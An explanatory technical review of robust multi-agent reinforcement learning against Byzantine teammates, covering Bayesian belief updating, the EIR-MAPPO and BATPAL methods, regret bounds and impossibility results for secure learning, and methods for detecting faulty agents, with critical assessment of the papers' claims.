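The agent gets its highest average score, 2/3 of a point per round, by always playing A (p = 1), but it scores 0 against an adversary. It would switch to tossing a coin only if it thought its partner was more likely to be faulty than loyal.

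An agent can do better by updating its belief about whether its partner is Byzantine. The table shows the probability it assigns to this under three assumptions about how a Byzantine partner plays, when loyal partners always play A.

| Partner's moves so far | Byzantine partners always play B | They toss a coin | They copy the convention until round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
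| A once | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| A five times | 0% | 1.5% | 33% |
| A ten times | 0% | 0.05% | 33% |
| B in the first round | 100% | 100% | Undefined |

The bottom right entry is undefined because neither a loyal partner nor that kind of saboteur would play B in the first round, and Bayes' rule can't update on an event with zero probability under every hypothesis. In practice, the agent should treat any mismatch as proof of a fault, because a loyal partner never causes one.

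This leads back to the strategy of playing A until the first mismatch and choosing at random afterwards, which scores 100 with a loyal partner. If an adversary plays A for k rounds before its first B, the average score is

k + 0 + (99 − k)/2 = 49.5 + k/2

The adversary does the most harm by attacking immediately, so the agent averages at least 49.5 points against it. Weighted by the prior, the agent's expected score is at least 83.2 points, compared with 66.7 for always playing A.

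### False alarms between loyal partners

This strategy works only if loyal agents never make mistakes. Suppose a loyal partner slips and plays B in 1% of rounds. The probability of at least one slip in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so about 63% of loyal pairs raise a false alarm and choose at random for the rest of the game. The average across all loyal pairs is then about 81 points, compared with 99 if they ignored the slips. If both agents slip in 1% of rounds, about 86% of loyal pairs raise a false alarm.

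An agent using Bayes' rule can allow for occasional slips by an honest partner. If a Byzantine partner tosses a coin every round, each mismatch multiplies the odds that the partner is Byzantine by 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01), and each match roughly halves them. After ten matches and one mismatch, the agent puts the probability that its partner is Byzantine at only 2.6%. A second mismatch in the next round raises it to 57%.

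Counting mismatches is a simpler way to allow for slips. The table shows what happens if an agent starts choosing at random only after one, two or three mismatches.

| Mismatches before the alarm | Loyal pairs with a false alarm | Average score of loyal pairs | Average score against the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 81 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 26% | 94 | 49 |
| 3 | 8% | 98 | 48.5 |

Waiting for a third mismatch gains 17 points with a loyal partner. Against an adversary it loses only one point, because that is the penalty for a mismatch. A robot whose partner might drop a heavy load may not be able to risk waiting for a second mistake.

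### How EIR-MAPPO learns a belief

Applying Bayes' rule exactly requires the other agents' policies, which an agent doesn't have during deployment. Li and colleagues' algorithm, EIR-MAPPO (ex interim robust MAPPO), trains a neural network to estimate the belief instead. Training repeats these steps:

1. **Draw the types.** Half of the episodes have no adversary, as described above.
2. **Play the episode.** A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past observations, estimates the probability that each agent is Byzantine. Each loyal agent's policy receives this estimate as an input. A separate adversary network controls the Byzantine agent, if there is one.
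3. **Train the belief network.** The algorithm drew the types, so it can check the estimates. For each agent, the penalty is −θ log p − (1 − θ) log(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the agent is Byzantine. If the agent is Byzantine, an estimate of 90% costs about 0.1 and an estimate of 10% costs about 2.3.
4. **Train the critic.** The critic estimates Q(s, ā, b), the expected return from state s when the environment receives the joint action ā and the agent's belief is b. The algorithm moves this estimate towards r + γQ(s′, ā′, b′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
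5. **Adjust the policies.** Loyal agents learn to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the adversary learns to choose actions that it rates poorly. A factor of 1 − θⁱ removes the Byzantine agent from the loyal update, since the loyal policy didn't choose the action that the environment received.
6. **Give the adversary extra updates.** The adversary learns in every training round. The other networks learn only in every tenth round in the matching game and every fifth in the other tests.

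The extra updates keep the adversary close to its most harmful response while the team changes slowly. Li and colleagues call the critic's equation the robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation because it combines an average over types with the usual relation between the values of successive steps. They prove that applying it repeatedly leads to the optimal values if the sets of states, actions and beliefs are finite.

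Li and colleagues also prove that the policies converge to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1 if the adversary learns fast enough relative to the team. But the proof assumes that a globally stable equilibrium exists and that training visits every combination of state, action and type infinitely often. Neural-network training guarantees neither condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that proving convergence with finite data and without restrictive assumptions remains an open problem. To make the adversary learn faster, they first tried a higher learning rate, but this made training unstable in the matching game, so they gave the adversary extra updates instead.

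### Three tests in which the others could manage alone

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in three environments:

- their two-state version of the matching game, played for 100 rounds
- a foraging game in which four agents cooperate to collect food on a 12 × 12 grid
- a StarCraft II battle between four Marines and three enemy Marines

They compared it with MAPPO, MADDPG, M3DDPG and RMAAC, a method designed for falsified observations. The fifth baseline, EAR-MAPPO, was EIR-MAPPO without the belief, which Li and colleagues treat as the ex ante approach. They also tested an ideal version that received the true types. There were four kinds of attack:

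- an adversary trained against the frozen team
- an agent that acted at random
- falsified observations, with errors of up to 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0
- an adversary trained against a different algorithm's team

Against adversaries trained to attack it, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return possible under attack in all three environments. It did about as well as a version given the agents' types, and cooperated about as well as MAPPO when every agent was loyal. Averaged over the attacks, its reward exceeded the baselines' by 5.81% in the matching game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

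In the StarCraft battle, damaged Marines fell back while a healthy one shielded them, and the team focused its fire on one enemy at a time. Teams trained with EAR-MAPPO sometimes retreated the same way but split their fire between two enemies.

EIR-MAPPO's gain in the matching game is small partly because deterministic teams can score well by luck. An attacker that learned to play B against a team that always plays A will match perfectly with a team that always plays B. Li and colleagues note that deterministic teams sometimes scored well this way. EIR-MAPPO's advantage in this game is its worst-case score, which an average over attacks can hide.

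The other two environments favoured inference because the loyal agents could succeed without the faulty one. Three Marines can beat three enemies, so a team loses little by ignoring a faulty fourth member. Li and colleagues also turned off collisions in the foraging game, so the adversary could not block its teammates, and StarCraft's rules prevented it from shooting them. Knowing which agent is faulty helps less when the task requires every agent, or when the faulty agent can obstruct the others.

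In their slides on the work, Li and colleagues claim robustness to 11 unseen attacks. The falsified observations were new to the team, but an adversary trained to minimise the team's return was a familiar kind of threat, because the team had faced one throughout training.

### What the dominance result covers

Li and colleagues also prove that the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante one as time goes to infinity, meaning that it does at least as well under the worst-case adversary whatever the true types are. They argue that if there are finitely many types and each has a prior above zero, the belief converges to the true types, after which the ex interim policy is the best one for those types.

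The theorem gives no rate of convergence, however, so it doesn't show that inference improves the return within a battle. Real episodes are finite, and early rewards count for more. In the StarCraft experiments, the discount factor γ was 0.95, so a reward 100 steps ahead carried less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. A belief that took 100 steps to become accurate would hardly affect the return.

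The belief also converges to the true types only if different types behave differently. If a saboteur copies the convention, the agent's suspicion stays at one third while it does so, but the saboteur does no harm during that time. An adversary that plays B in 1% of rounds looks exactly like a loyal partner that slips, but the team loses only one point per game as a result. This gap in the theorem matters when a single late action can do great damage, as in the version of the game where the last round counts for 100 points.

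### Would an ex ante policy already update?

Li and colleagues' ex ante policy can depend on the history, but their formula weights the types by their prior probabilities after every history. If the formula is taken literally, an agent could see its partner play B 50 times and still choose as if the chance of a fault were one third.

Designers who choose a complete plan in advance have no reason to choose one that ignores evidence from play. In the matching game, playing A until the first mismatch averages at least 83.2 under the prior, while always playing A averages 66.7. Designers who compare these rules using only the prior will therefore prefer the one that responds to a mismatch.

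The same reasoning applies to other games. Let V_θ(H) be the expected return after history H when the types are θ, and hold the attacker's policy fixed. The contribution of H to the average under the prior is

Σ p(θ) p(H | θ) V_θ(H) = p(H) × Σ p(θ | H) V_θ(H), with both sums over θ

A policy that maximises the left side also maximises the average under the updated belief on the right. The best policy chosen in advance therefore already accounts for the updated belief after every history that can occur, so the theorem shows an advantage only over policies that do not use their full observation history.

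Li and colleagues list a feed-forward policy network for both EIR-MAPPO and EAR-MAPPO. Such a network has no memory, so it reacts only to its current input. EIR-MAPPO does have memory, because its belief network is recurrent. When Li and colleagues removed the belief to create EAR-MAPPO, they also removed the memory, so comparing the two methods can't show whether the belief or the memory made the difference. Giving the ex ante policy a recurrent network of similar size would help separate the two effects.

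A belief network could be useful even if a policy with memory can learn to infer types by itself, because the belief network learns directly from the true types, while the policy learns from rewards that also depend on everything else in the battle.

### Falsified observations and unfamiliar faults

EIR-MAPPO resisted falsified observations even though it was not trained against them. But Li, Mao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the EIR-MAPPO paper, warn that policies trained to handle action noise may still fail when observations are wrong.

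The two findings are compatible, because EIR-MAPPO's team trained against full control of one agent rather than mild noise. But this training doesn't protect the team if every agent's observations are wrong, because the loyal agents then form their beliefs from false observations too. EIR-MAPPO's tests are too narrow to show that it resists observation attacks in general, since they altered only one agent's observations at a time and didn't include the robot hands, drones and power grids of the later study.

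The belief network also learns how common faults are in training. Suppose it gives a partner a 90% chance of being Byzantine after training with a starting probability of one third. If only one partner in a thousand is faulty in deployment, the same evidence supports a probability of about 1.8%. A team that acts on the uncorrected figure will often suspect loyal members. Two other problems are that a shared prior may be wrong and that loyal agents can come to suspect different teammates.

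The network learns to recognise the adversaries used in training, so it may mistake a Byzantine agent that behaves differently for a loyal one. It may also detect a fault but trigger a response suited to a different attack.

### Adversaries with unknown goals

Kazari and Dán address this problem by training against adversaries that differ in how much harm they do. The matching game shows why the difference matters. Suppose a partner plays B in the first round and A in the other 99. An agent that always plays A scores 99 with this partner, while one that chooses at random after the first mismatch averages 49.5, the same as it would against the worst possible saboteur.

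They measure such losses by regret, which is the gap between the best possible return against a particular adversary and the return the team actually gets:

Regret(π, ρ) = max over π′ of V(π′, ρ) − V(π, ρ)

Here ρ is the adversary's policy. An agent that knew its partner would open with B could match it in every round and score 100, so the agent that switches to random play has a regret of 50.5. Bayesian regret averages regret over the prior on which agent is faulty and what that agent's objective is.

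The model can represent each possible goal by a single type from 0 to 1 because any bounded set of reward functions for a finite game has no more members than that interval. The types are only labels, so two agents with types 0.40 and 0.41 may have entirely different goals, and splitting the interval into equal parts wouldn't group similar adversaries.

### Sorting adversaries by severity

Kazari and Dán instead group adversaries by how much they harm an ordinary cooperative team, which they call the reference team. The severity of an adversary's policy ρ is

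η = (V_max − V(π₀, ρ)) / (V_max − V_min)

Here π₀ is the reference team's policy and V_max is its return when every agent is loyal. V_min is its return when the agent in question does as much harm as it can. In the matching game, V_max is 100 and V_min is 0 if the reference agents always play A. A partner that plays B in 30 rounds lowers the return to 70, so its severity is 0.3.

Severity is divided into K equal bands. With K = 4, this partner falls in the second band, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5. Loyal agents then form beliefs about which agent, if any, is faulty and which band its severity falls in. A team of five has 21 possibilities: four for each agent and one in which everyone is loyal.

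The method, BATPAL (Bayesian type-partitioned adversarial learning), trains an adversary for each band to do as much harm as possible to the current team while staying within that band:

min over ρ of V(π, ρ), subject to l ≤ V(π₀, ρ) ≤ h

In the second band of the matching game, the limits l and h are 50 and 75. Kazari and Dán call this approach externally constrained reinforcement learning because the limits and the objective apply to different sets of episodes. The adversary plays some episodes with the current team to measure harm and others with the reference team to check its severity.

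To enforce the limits, the method adds a penalty that grows as the adversary approaches either edge of its band:

V(π, ρ) − λ log(V(π₀, ρ) − l) − λ log(h − V(π₀, ρ))

Kazari and Dán prove that one version of this procedure converges, with high probability, to a point where the gradient is nearly zero. That version needs many episodes and step sizes that take a lot of computation. The practical version uses the update limits of PPO, the algorithm behind MAPPO, and steers the adversary back towards the middle of its band if it gets too close to an edge or leaves the band. The loyal agents learn with a belief network much like that of EIR-MAPPO, which Kazari and Dán describe as a special case of BATPAL with only one adversarial type.

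They also prove that if the agents can see the full state, a policy trained for band k has a regret of at most k(V_max − V_min)/K against any adversary in that band. With four bands, the limit for the mildest is a quarter of the limit for the most severe. This doesn't show that robust training helps, because by the definition of severity, an adversary in band k lowers the reference team's return by at most the same amount, so the ordinary team already meets the bound. The bound also applies only to a policy trained for one known faulty agent and band, whereas BATPAL's team has to infer both.

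### How BATPAL performed

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with four severity bands in foraging, StarCraft and Spread, a task where three agents cover a set of landmarks. They compared it with MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO and two other robust methods, Generalized Maxmin and RAP. The table shows some of the results without an attack and against ACT, an adversary trained to minimise the team's reward. None of the five methods had trained against ACT. The last column is for a defender that was given the adversary's type and had trained against it.

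| Task | Attack | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | None | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | ACT | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Spread, 3 agents | None | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spread, 3 agents | ACT | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | ACT | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
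| StarCraft, 10 mixed units | None | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 10 mixed units | ACT | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The StarCraft figures are win rates. The others are rescaled rewards. In foraging, 0 stands for a reward of 0.40 and 1 for a reward of 0.74, which exaggerates differences. BATPAL's 0.35 under attack is therefore a reward of about 0.52, compared with 0.45 for EIR-MAPPO.

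Two further adversaries, DYN-1 and DYN-2, balanced harm against the risk of detection. Across the four tasks and all three new adversaries, BATPAL beat the other four methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was DYN-2 in the five-unit battle, where RAP won 74% of the time and BATPAL 71%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers trained new adversaries against each finished team, which would be a harder test.

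BATPAL also matched or beat MAPPO when no agent was faulty, even though its uniform prior over types put an adversary in most training episodes. It took 10–19% longer to train than EIR-MAPPO.

Two of the paper's claims are too strong. It claims that BATPAL almost always outperforms the other robust methods against the adversaries those methods trained with, but in these four tasks it did so in 7 of 12 cases. In an additional battle with 11 Marines, EIR-MAPPO won 51% against the adversary from its own training, while BATPAL won 29%. The paper also claims that BATPAL comes close to zero regret against various unseen attacks. That fits the results against ACT in Spread and StarCraft, but in the five-unit battle BATPAL won 52% against DYN-1, while the defender that knew the type won 83%.

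The results are also an independent test of EIR-MAPPO, and they are less favourable than its designers' own results. EIR-MAPPO lost much of its cooperative performance in foraging, and ACT lowered its score below MAPPO's in both foraging and Spread. In the five-unit battle, it won only 20% of the time against the adversary it was trained against. That battle is harder than four Marines against three because the remaining four units may not be strong enough to win. But a defender that knew the type won 65%, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Kazari and Dán used the original code, though they may have tuned their own method more carefully for these tasks.

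### What the belief contributes

When Kazari and Dán trained BATPAL without its belief network, its win rate against ACT in the five-unit battle fell from 72% to 33%. Giving the policy the adversary's true type instead of an estimate raised the win rate only to 34%. They suggest that the type indicates how severe an attack is but not what kind it is.

Memory could also explain this result. BATPAL's policy network is feed-forward, as in EIR-MAPPO, but its belief network is recurrent. The true type is fixed during an episode, while the estimate changes with what the adversary has just done. The policy may therefore benefit from the information about recent events that the estimate carries, even if the estimate is less accurate than the true type. As with EIR-MAPPO, testing a recurrent policy without a belief network would help settle the question.

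How the training adversaries differed from one another also mattered. When Kazari and Dán replaced the severity bands with four fixed adversaries that balanced harm and detectability differently, the win rate against DYN-1 fell from 52% to 14%. In the same battle, BATPAL's win rate against ACT was 16% with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. In Spread, its score rose only from 0.79 with three bands to 0.89 with five.

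For attacks on several agents, Kazari and Dán treat the group of faulty agents as one agent with a joint action. They trained a ten-unit StarCraft team to handle three faulty members. Against ACT, the team won 32% of battles when two members were faulty. When three were faulty, neither it nor the other methods tested won any. This approach also requires the team to have a prior probability for each possible group of faulty agents and to train against each one.

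## What a team can learn when the attack is hidden

EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL learn to recognise a faulty agent in training episodes where the algorithm knows which agent is faulty. A team that learns during deployment doesn't have this information. Sun and Wang ask how well such a team can protect itself when it also has no prior over which agents are faulty and never sees the actions its members actually take.

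Their model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is simpler than a Dec-POMDP. One central policy uses the full public state s to choose a planned joint action a for all the agents. A fixed but unknown group of Byzantine agents can replace their own parts of each planned action, and the team observes only its planned actions, the rewards and the states. The team plays K episodes of H stages each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every stage.

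A policy's guaranteed return, W(π), is its expected return against the most harmful overwrites, and v* is the highest guaranteed return any policy can reach. Maximin training uses a simulator to search for a policy that reaches v*. In Sun and Wang's setting, the team has to find such a policy during the attack, without knowing who is Byzantine or how the environment responds to each joint action.

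### Whether the attacker sees the plan

Suppose the second agent in the matching game is Byzantine and the team plays a single round. An informed attacker, which sees the plan before it acts, can always force a mismatch, so the team's guaranteed score is 0 even if the team chooses its action by tossing a coin.

A blind attacker may know the probability p that the first agent plays A, but it doesn't see the move. The guaranteed average is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the first agent chooses its move by tossing a fair coin.

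An attacker can sometimes infer its partner's move even when the planner tells each agent only its own. Suppose the planner tosses one coin and orders either AA or BB. A Byzantine agent ordered to play A then knows that its partner will also play A, so it plays B. To guarantee 1/2, the planner must choose the first agent's move independently of the second agent's order, but then two loyal agents match only half the time.

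### Squares, lines and random plans

Sun and Wang turn both cases into robust MDPs, in which the outcome probabilities are uncertain and the team prepares for the worst case in a given set. The form of this set depends on what the attacker sees. The table lists the fixed rules a Byzantine agent could follow in one round of the matching game.

| Byzantine agent's rule | Score if its partner plays A | Score if its partner plays B | Who can follow it |
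|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 1 | 0 | Either attacker |
| Always play B | 0 | 1 | Either attacker |
| Copy the partner | 1 | 1 | Informed attacker only |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 0 | Informed attacker only |

If the two scores are the coordinates of a point, the informed attacker's rules produce the corners of a square, and it can reach any point inside by choosing among the rules at random. A blind attacker can reach only the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so lowering one move's score raises the other's by the same amount.

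The square is an example of rectangularity, which means that the attacker's choice in one situation doesn't restrict its choice in another. A robust MDP is (s, a)-rectangular if the attacker can choose separately for each combination of state and planned action. It is s-rectangular if the attacker can choose separately for each state but must make the same choice for all the actions the team might plan there. Sun and Wang prove that an informed attacker produces an (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP and a blind attacker produces an s-rectangular one. In both cases, the robust MDP includes every outcome distribution the attacker can cause and no others.

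The guaranteed value of a state can then be calculated backwards from the last stage:

Informed attacker: V(s) = max over plans a, min over overwrites u, of E[r + V(s′)]

Blind attacker: V(s) = max over probabilities p, min over overwrites u, of Σ p(a) E[r + V(s′)], with the sum over plans a

In the second formula, one overwrite has to serve against the whole mixture of plans, which is why mixing them can help.

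This calculation depends on rectangularity. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), finding the worst case for even one fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. The best policies may also need both randomness and memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that uniformly optimal policies, which are best from every starting state, exist for every reward function exactly when the set is rectangular.

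In both of Sun and Wang's models, the team can play optimally knowing only the current stage and state. Some deterministic policy is optimal against an informed attacker, but a blind attacker can make randomness necessary, as in the matching game. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives the same division for robust MDPs without a fixed end, provided that the s-rectangular sets are convex (they contain every mixture of their members).

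But randomness doesn't always help against a blind attacker. In the lifting example, working alone guarantees 3 and lifting guarantees 0, so any mixture of the two guarantees less than 3.

Sun and Wang's results also require that the attacker have no budget shared across stages. If it could overwrite only two actions per episode, overwriting one early would leave only one for later stages, so its choices would no longer be independent.

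### Return regret and security regret

To measure how well a team learns, Sun and Wang compare three quantities in each episode k: the best guaranteed return v*, the guaranteed return W(πₖ) of the team's policy πₖ, and that policy's expected return mₖ against the actual attack.

- Return regret is the sum of v* − mₖ over all K episodes.
- The response gap, D, is the sum of mₖ − W(πₖ).
- Security regret is the sum of v* − W(πₖ).

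Adding and subtracting mₖ links them:

v* − W(πₖ) = (v* − mₖ) + (mₖ − W(πₖ))

Summed over the episodes, this gives

security regret = return regret + response gap

The response gap is never negative, because no actual attack can do more harm than the worst possible one. Return regret can be negative if the attacker is mild. Suppose a robot in the lifting example lifts in all 100 episodes with a Byzantine partner. Here v* is 3 and the guaranteed return of lifting is 0.

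| What the partner did | Return regret | Response gap | Security regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped every time | −700 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Helped half the time | −200 | 500 | 300 |
| Never helped | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Security regret is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the policies the team chose. It measures exposure, so a team can have high security regret without having lost anything. Kazari and Dán's regret instead compares a team with the best possible response to the particular adversary it met.

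The team can estimate mₖ from its rewards, but it can't calculate the response gap from them because W(πₖ) depends on attacks that may never have happened.

### Two worlds that look the same

Sun and Wang prove that this missing information can make secure learning impossible. Their example has one state, one stage per episode and two agents with two actions each. The second agent, which the team may even know is Byzantine, can either help or sabotage. If it helps, the reward is 1 whatever the first agent does. If it sabotages, the reward is 1 only if the first agent chose the safe action, which is A in one possible world and B in the other.

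| First agent's action | Partner helps, either world | Partner sabotages, A is safe | Partner sabotages, B is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the Byzantine agent always helps, the team earns 1 in every episode in both worlds. The team sees the same observations in each, so any learning algorithm behaves the same way in both.

Let p be the probability that the algorithm chooses A in some episode. Its guaranteed return is p if A is safe and 1 − p if B is safe. Always choosing the safe action guarantees 1, so v* is 1 in both worlds. The security regret for this episode is 1 − p if A is safe and p if B is safe, and these two regrets add up to 1 for any p.

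Over K episodes, the team's expected security regrets in the two worlds add up to K, so at least one of them is K/2 or more. A team that always plays A has a security regret of zero if A is safe and K if B is safe. A team that chooses by coin toss has an expected security regret of K/2 in both worlds. Return regret is zero in every case because the team always earns the full reward. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee that its average security regret per episode will shrink towards zero for every possible attack.

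In this example, the team wouldn't know what sabotage would do even if it could see every overwrite, because it would only ever see the second agent help. Experimenting in the field wouldn't help either, because if the planner ordered the second agent to practise sabotage, that agent would overwrite the order and help.

### What a good record is worth

A long run of good results is therefore evidence of how a team performs while its faulty member behaves as it has so far, not proof that the team is secure. If robot 3 has held its end of the load in 1,000 lifts, the other robots have learned little about which grip would save the load if robot 3 let go.

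A harsher attacker makes secure learning easier, so an attacker that wants the team to stay vulnerable should do less harm than it could. If the Byzantine agents always respond in the most harmful way to the team's current policy, the response gap is zero and low return regret implies low security regret. If each attack comes within ε of the worst, the gap is at most εK.

How much this harms the team depends on what happens when the attacker stops helping. In the example with two worlds, a team that loses one episode to sabotage learns which action is safe and can use it from then on. But if that episode involves a collision or a dropped load, the team may learn this too late to prevent the damage.

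Designers can supply the missing information before deployment by testing what sabotage does, either in a simulator or with loyal robots that sabotage on command. The impossibility result applies to teams that can learn only from their own public record.

### How fast the team can learn

For the informed attacker, Sun and Wang also give a learning method with a guarantee:

expected security regret ≤ 114 H² S √(A K Λ) + E[D]

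| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Stages per episode |
| S | Number of public states |
| A | Number of joint actions |
| K | Number of episodes |
| Λ | A logarithmic factor, ln(128H²A) + 2 ln(K + 1) + 4 ln K |
| E[D] | Expected response gap |

The first term limits the expected return regret, whatever the attacker does. It grows roughly with the square root of K, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term may not shrink, and the two-world example shows that no method could remove it.

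The bound doesn't depend on how many agents are Byzantine, but it grows quickly with the size of the team because its first term scales with the square root of the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and a sixth raises that to a million. Each extra agent with ten actions therefore multiplies the first term by about 3.2, and the team needs about ten times as many episodes to bring the average back down.

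Security regret cannot exceed HK, so the bound is informative only when it is below HK. Even with one stage, one state and no response gap, that takes about 5 million episodes for two agents with two actions each, and about 225 billion for five agents with ten actions each. These figures come from a worst-case bound with a large constant, so a real team might learn much faster. Sun and Wang leave the best possible rate as an open problem.

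Their method considers candidate claims of the form "in state s, plan a secures at least this much return", without trying to work out who is Byzantine or what the overwrites were. Before each episode, it keeps the candidates that fit its record well enough and chooses a probability distribution over policies that balances a high return against learning more. It then draws one policy from this distribution, uses it for the episode and updates its predictions.

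The decision framework comes from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). In this framework, each decision has a convex set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may choose any of them. Applied directly to Sun and Wang's problem, it gives a regret bound that grows with S^(3/2), where S is the number of states. Sun and Wang reduce this to S by using one set of estimates about the future for all the states at a stage, which makes the bound ten times smaller for 100 states. They compare their bound with an earlier one by Tian and colleagues (2021), which grows faster with the number of episodes K (K^(2/3) instead of K^(1/2)) but more slowly with the number of states (S^(1/3) instead of S).

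The main practical obstacle is choosing a distribution over policies. Sun and Wang assume a decision oracle, a procedure that always finds a nearly optimal distribution, but they don't provide an efficient way to build the oracle. Appel and Kosoy don't address computational efficiency either. With 100,000 joint actions and only ten states, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to assign a joint action to each state at a single stage, so checking them all is infeasible.

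The number of states is also a problem, because the first term of the bound is proportional to S. Four robots on the foraging game's 12 × 12 grid can be arranged in more than 400 million ways. The guarantee also requires a central policy, a fully visible state and a Byzantine group that never changes. Sun and Wang report no experiments, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a task like those in the earlier studies.

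### Detecting faulty agents from their behaviour

If the team can see what its members do, it can also look for the attacker directly. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) presents a method that learns how likely a normal robot is to take each action, then flags robots whose actions are too improbable on average. Because the method uses an average, normal actions can mask earlier improbable ones. It correctly flagged one aggressive robot at the start of a task, but the robot then took enough normal actions to raise its average above the threshold. Detection rates settled after 10 to 20 time steps for every kind of antagonist except a "sneaky" robot that waited longer before doing harm.

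*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looks for Byzantine traffic lights in simulated road grids. The method records how each light moves between combinations of traffic situation and action, since a light stuck on one phase leaves a much simpler pattern than a normal one. It also uses how likely the trained lights are to communicate with their neighbours. An anomaly detector then ranks the lights by how unusual they are.

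The table shows results for the version that feeds both kinds of evidence to one detector. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty light ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal one, averaged over grids with 10%, 20% and 30% faulty lights. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column is for a simple check that looks only for unusual observations.

| Attack | 25 lights | 100 lights | Simple check, 100 lights |
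|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on one phase | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Faulty lights all aim for the same phase | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Inverted queue readings | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Random noise in readings | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The method worked well only on the larger grid, and only when the attack changed the lights' actions directly. None of the four attacks was designed to avoid detection. Ranking the lights by reward gave exactly 0.5 in every case, perhaps because the lights all received the same reward, as agents in a Dec-POMDP do.

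A detector with a high ranking score can still flag several working lights. With ten of 100 lights stuck on one phase, the ranking score was 0.98. Murimi told the detector to flag ten lights, but on average only 7.6 of those were faulty. In deployment, nobody would know how many lights to flag. Cutting communication with the flagged lights didn't reliably reduce the damage, and in one condition with random noise it made traffic significantly worse.

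A loyal agent may also look faulty because it is reacting to a faulty one. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a method that tries to find where a failure began. The method first measures how sensitive each agent's policy is to small changes in its observation, and flags the first agent to go well outside its normal range. It then uses the critic to estimate which teammates' actions most influenced that agent, and follows the influence back to a likely source.

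In one episode with five agents, the researchers attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 triggered the first alarm, at step 7. Tracing the influence back from that alarm correctly identified agent 3. Across two tasks and two learning algorithms, this method found the attacked agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. These figures come only from episodes with an attack, so they don't measure how often the method would flag an agent when none had been attacked. The method also assumes a single source of failure and requires records of fault-free runs to establish what is normal.

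All three methods need evidence that the team in Sun and Wang's model lacks, such as the actions each agent takes. The impossibility result holds even when the team knows exactly who is Byzantine, so detection alone wouldn't remove it. Detection becomes useful if the team can then do something the model doesn't allow, such as cutting the faulty robot's motors.
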